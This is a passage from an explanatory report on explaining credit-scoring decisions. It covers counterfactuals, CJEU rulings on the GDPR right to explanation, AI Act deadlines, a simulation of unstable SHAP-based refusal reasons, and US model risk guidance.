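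Unlike SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation requires the cut-off but no reference group. Someone must also decide which features a person can change and which changes count as small. Paying off a fifth of a credit limit may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, who could work more hours instead. The model contains no information about how hard each change is for a given applicant, so a lender would do better to offer several options than to present one as the shortest route.

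With a linear model, the lender can solve for the change needed for approval. With boosted trees, it has to search by running the model on altered files, each of which must describe a possible applicant. If the lender raises the income in a file, for example, it also has to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio.

Even a correct counterfactual only describes how the model's decision would change if the applicant's file were edited. If Clara pays down her card with a loan from another bank, the new loan may raise her score again. The lender may also retrain the model or move the cut-off before she reapplies. Approval at 50% utilisation also doesn't mean that lowering her utilisation made her less likely to default.

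### The European right to an explanation

American law doesn't require the lender to describe what would have changed the decision. European law comes closer to requiring this. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an automated decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted this right in two cases about credit.

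The first, the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA calculates a score and the lender decides, so it was unclear which of them, if either, made an automated decision. As the law firm Noerr explains in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, the Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Scoring companies can therefore owe people an explanation directly.

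The judgment may also matter to the banks that told the ECB that their models only support human decisions. It concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it does not settle the case of a loan officer who almost always follows the bank's own score. But it weakens the argument that a person's signature is enough to exempt a decision from the rules.

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also supplied information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated the customer as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose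 the data it had used, the formula, the value it assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value, which together would amount to the scorecard.

The Court's ruling was less technical. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Communicating an algorithm alone is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

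The Court did not name SHAP or any other method. A global ranking would probably fail its test because, like the remark about equal weighting, it does not explain how the company arrived at a particular customer's score. A list of SHAP values in log-odds would not be intelligible to most people. The Court seems to have had in mind something much closer to a letter to Clara that lists the data used, gives income and utilisation as the main reasons, and states that she would have passed with a utilisation of 50%.

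The EU's AI Act adds further duties, but most of them do not apply yet. Annex III of the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The obligations for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley summarises the amending law in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both confirm the new date.

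Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. It also does not specify a method for producing the explanation.

The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable feature rankings are such a circumstance. Their reading is reasonable where a lender bases its refusal letters on those rankings, but it does not come from a regulator.

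### Twenty-five models and one letter

Retraining a credit-scoring model can change the reason in a refusal letter. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were types of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the main reason for each refusal across the models. The main reason differed between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, and the top two reasons were unstable for 71.8%.

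The 43.2% figure appears to count any difference among the 25 models, so it is higher than the chance that retraining once would change a letter. If only one model differed from the other 24 in each case, two models picked at random would differ for only 3.5% of all refused applicants. If the models were split more evenly, the chance would be several times higher. The paper doesn't report how the models split.

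Applicants might also not see many of the changes. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8% of refused applicants. Regulation B's main sample letter has one entry for "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", so a lender using that phrase would send the same letter whether the reason was salary or bonus. It is less clear whether the lender may do so, given the appendix's instruction to name distinct factors separately. The simulated data, with five interchangeable kinds of income, were also designed to be a hard case.

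In another of their simulations, the ranking was more stable than in the paper's opening example. In that example, a lender's model ranks income above the debt-to-income ratio in about half of all training runs, with a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 between the two. When the researchers simulated credit data with a correlation of 0.99, the order changed only 8% of the time over 25 models. That figure is for the global ranking, and the reasons given to an individual applicant can be more or less stable.

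Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of individual cases are, on average, at least as unstable as the global ranking, because averaging over many people smooths out differences between models. This is plausible for the size of a SHAP value, but it doesn't always hold for the order. Suppose every retrained model gives the August and September bills almost the same weight. Their global order is then close to random. But if an applicant's August bill is 30 thousand above average and the September bill only 5 thousand above, August will rank first for that person in every model. A lender that wants to know how stable its letters are should therefore score a sample of refused applicants with several retrained models and compare the letters, rather than rely on a test of the global ranking.

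### What averaging does for the applicant

When Caraker and colleagues averaged the SHAP values of the 25 models, every refused applicant had a stable main reason, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases. As with German Credit, a single average would look perfectly stable whatever the true rate of instability, and the paper doesn't mention comparing several averages for this experiment.

A stable reason can still be false if the lender deploys only one of the models. Suppose the deployed model uses salary but not bonuses, while the average across the models gives some weight to both. An applicant with a normal salary and no bonus could receive a letter that lists the missing bonus as a reason for refusal, even though bonuses had no effect on the score. Regulation B allows only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored.

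The deployed model's reasons can be accurate even when explanations are unstable across models. Salary can be the true reason under one model and bonus under another. The applicant can fairly object that the choice between them was arbitrary. The lender can reduce this arbitrariness by deploying the ensemble or by removing overlapping features before training. If it does neither, it should take the reasons from the model used for the decision and keep the averaged values for its own records.

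### What bank supervisors expect

Caraker and colleagues recommend their averaged ranking partly as a way to meet SR 11-7, the 2011 American guidance on model risk management. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including boosted credit-scoring models. It recommends critical review by independent experts, tests against real outcomes and continued monitoring. It discusses explanations only briefly. When examining a model's theory is impractical, it suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models, but it does not name SHAP or any other measure.

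The guidance is also not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act when poor management of a model leads to a violation of law. An inaccurate refusal letter could be such a violation, because ECOA and Regulation B, which are binding, require the bank to give specific reasons.
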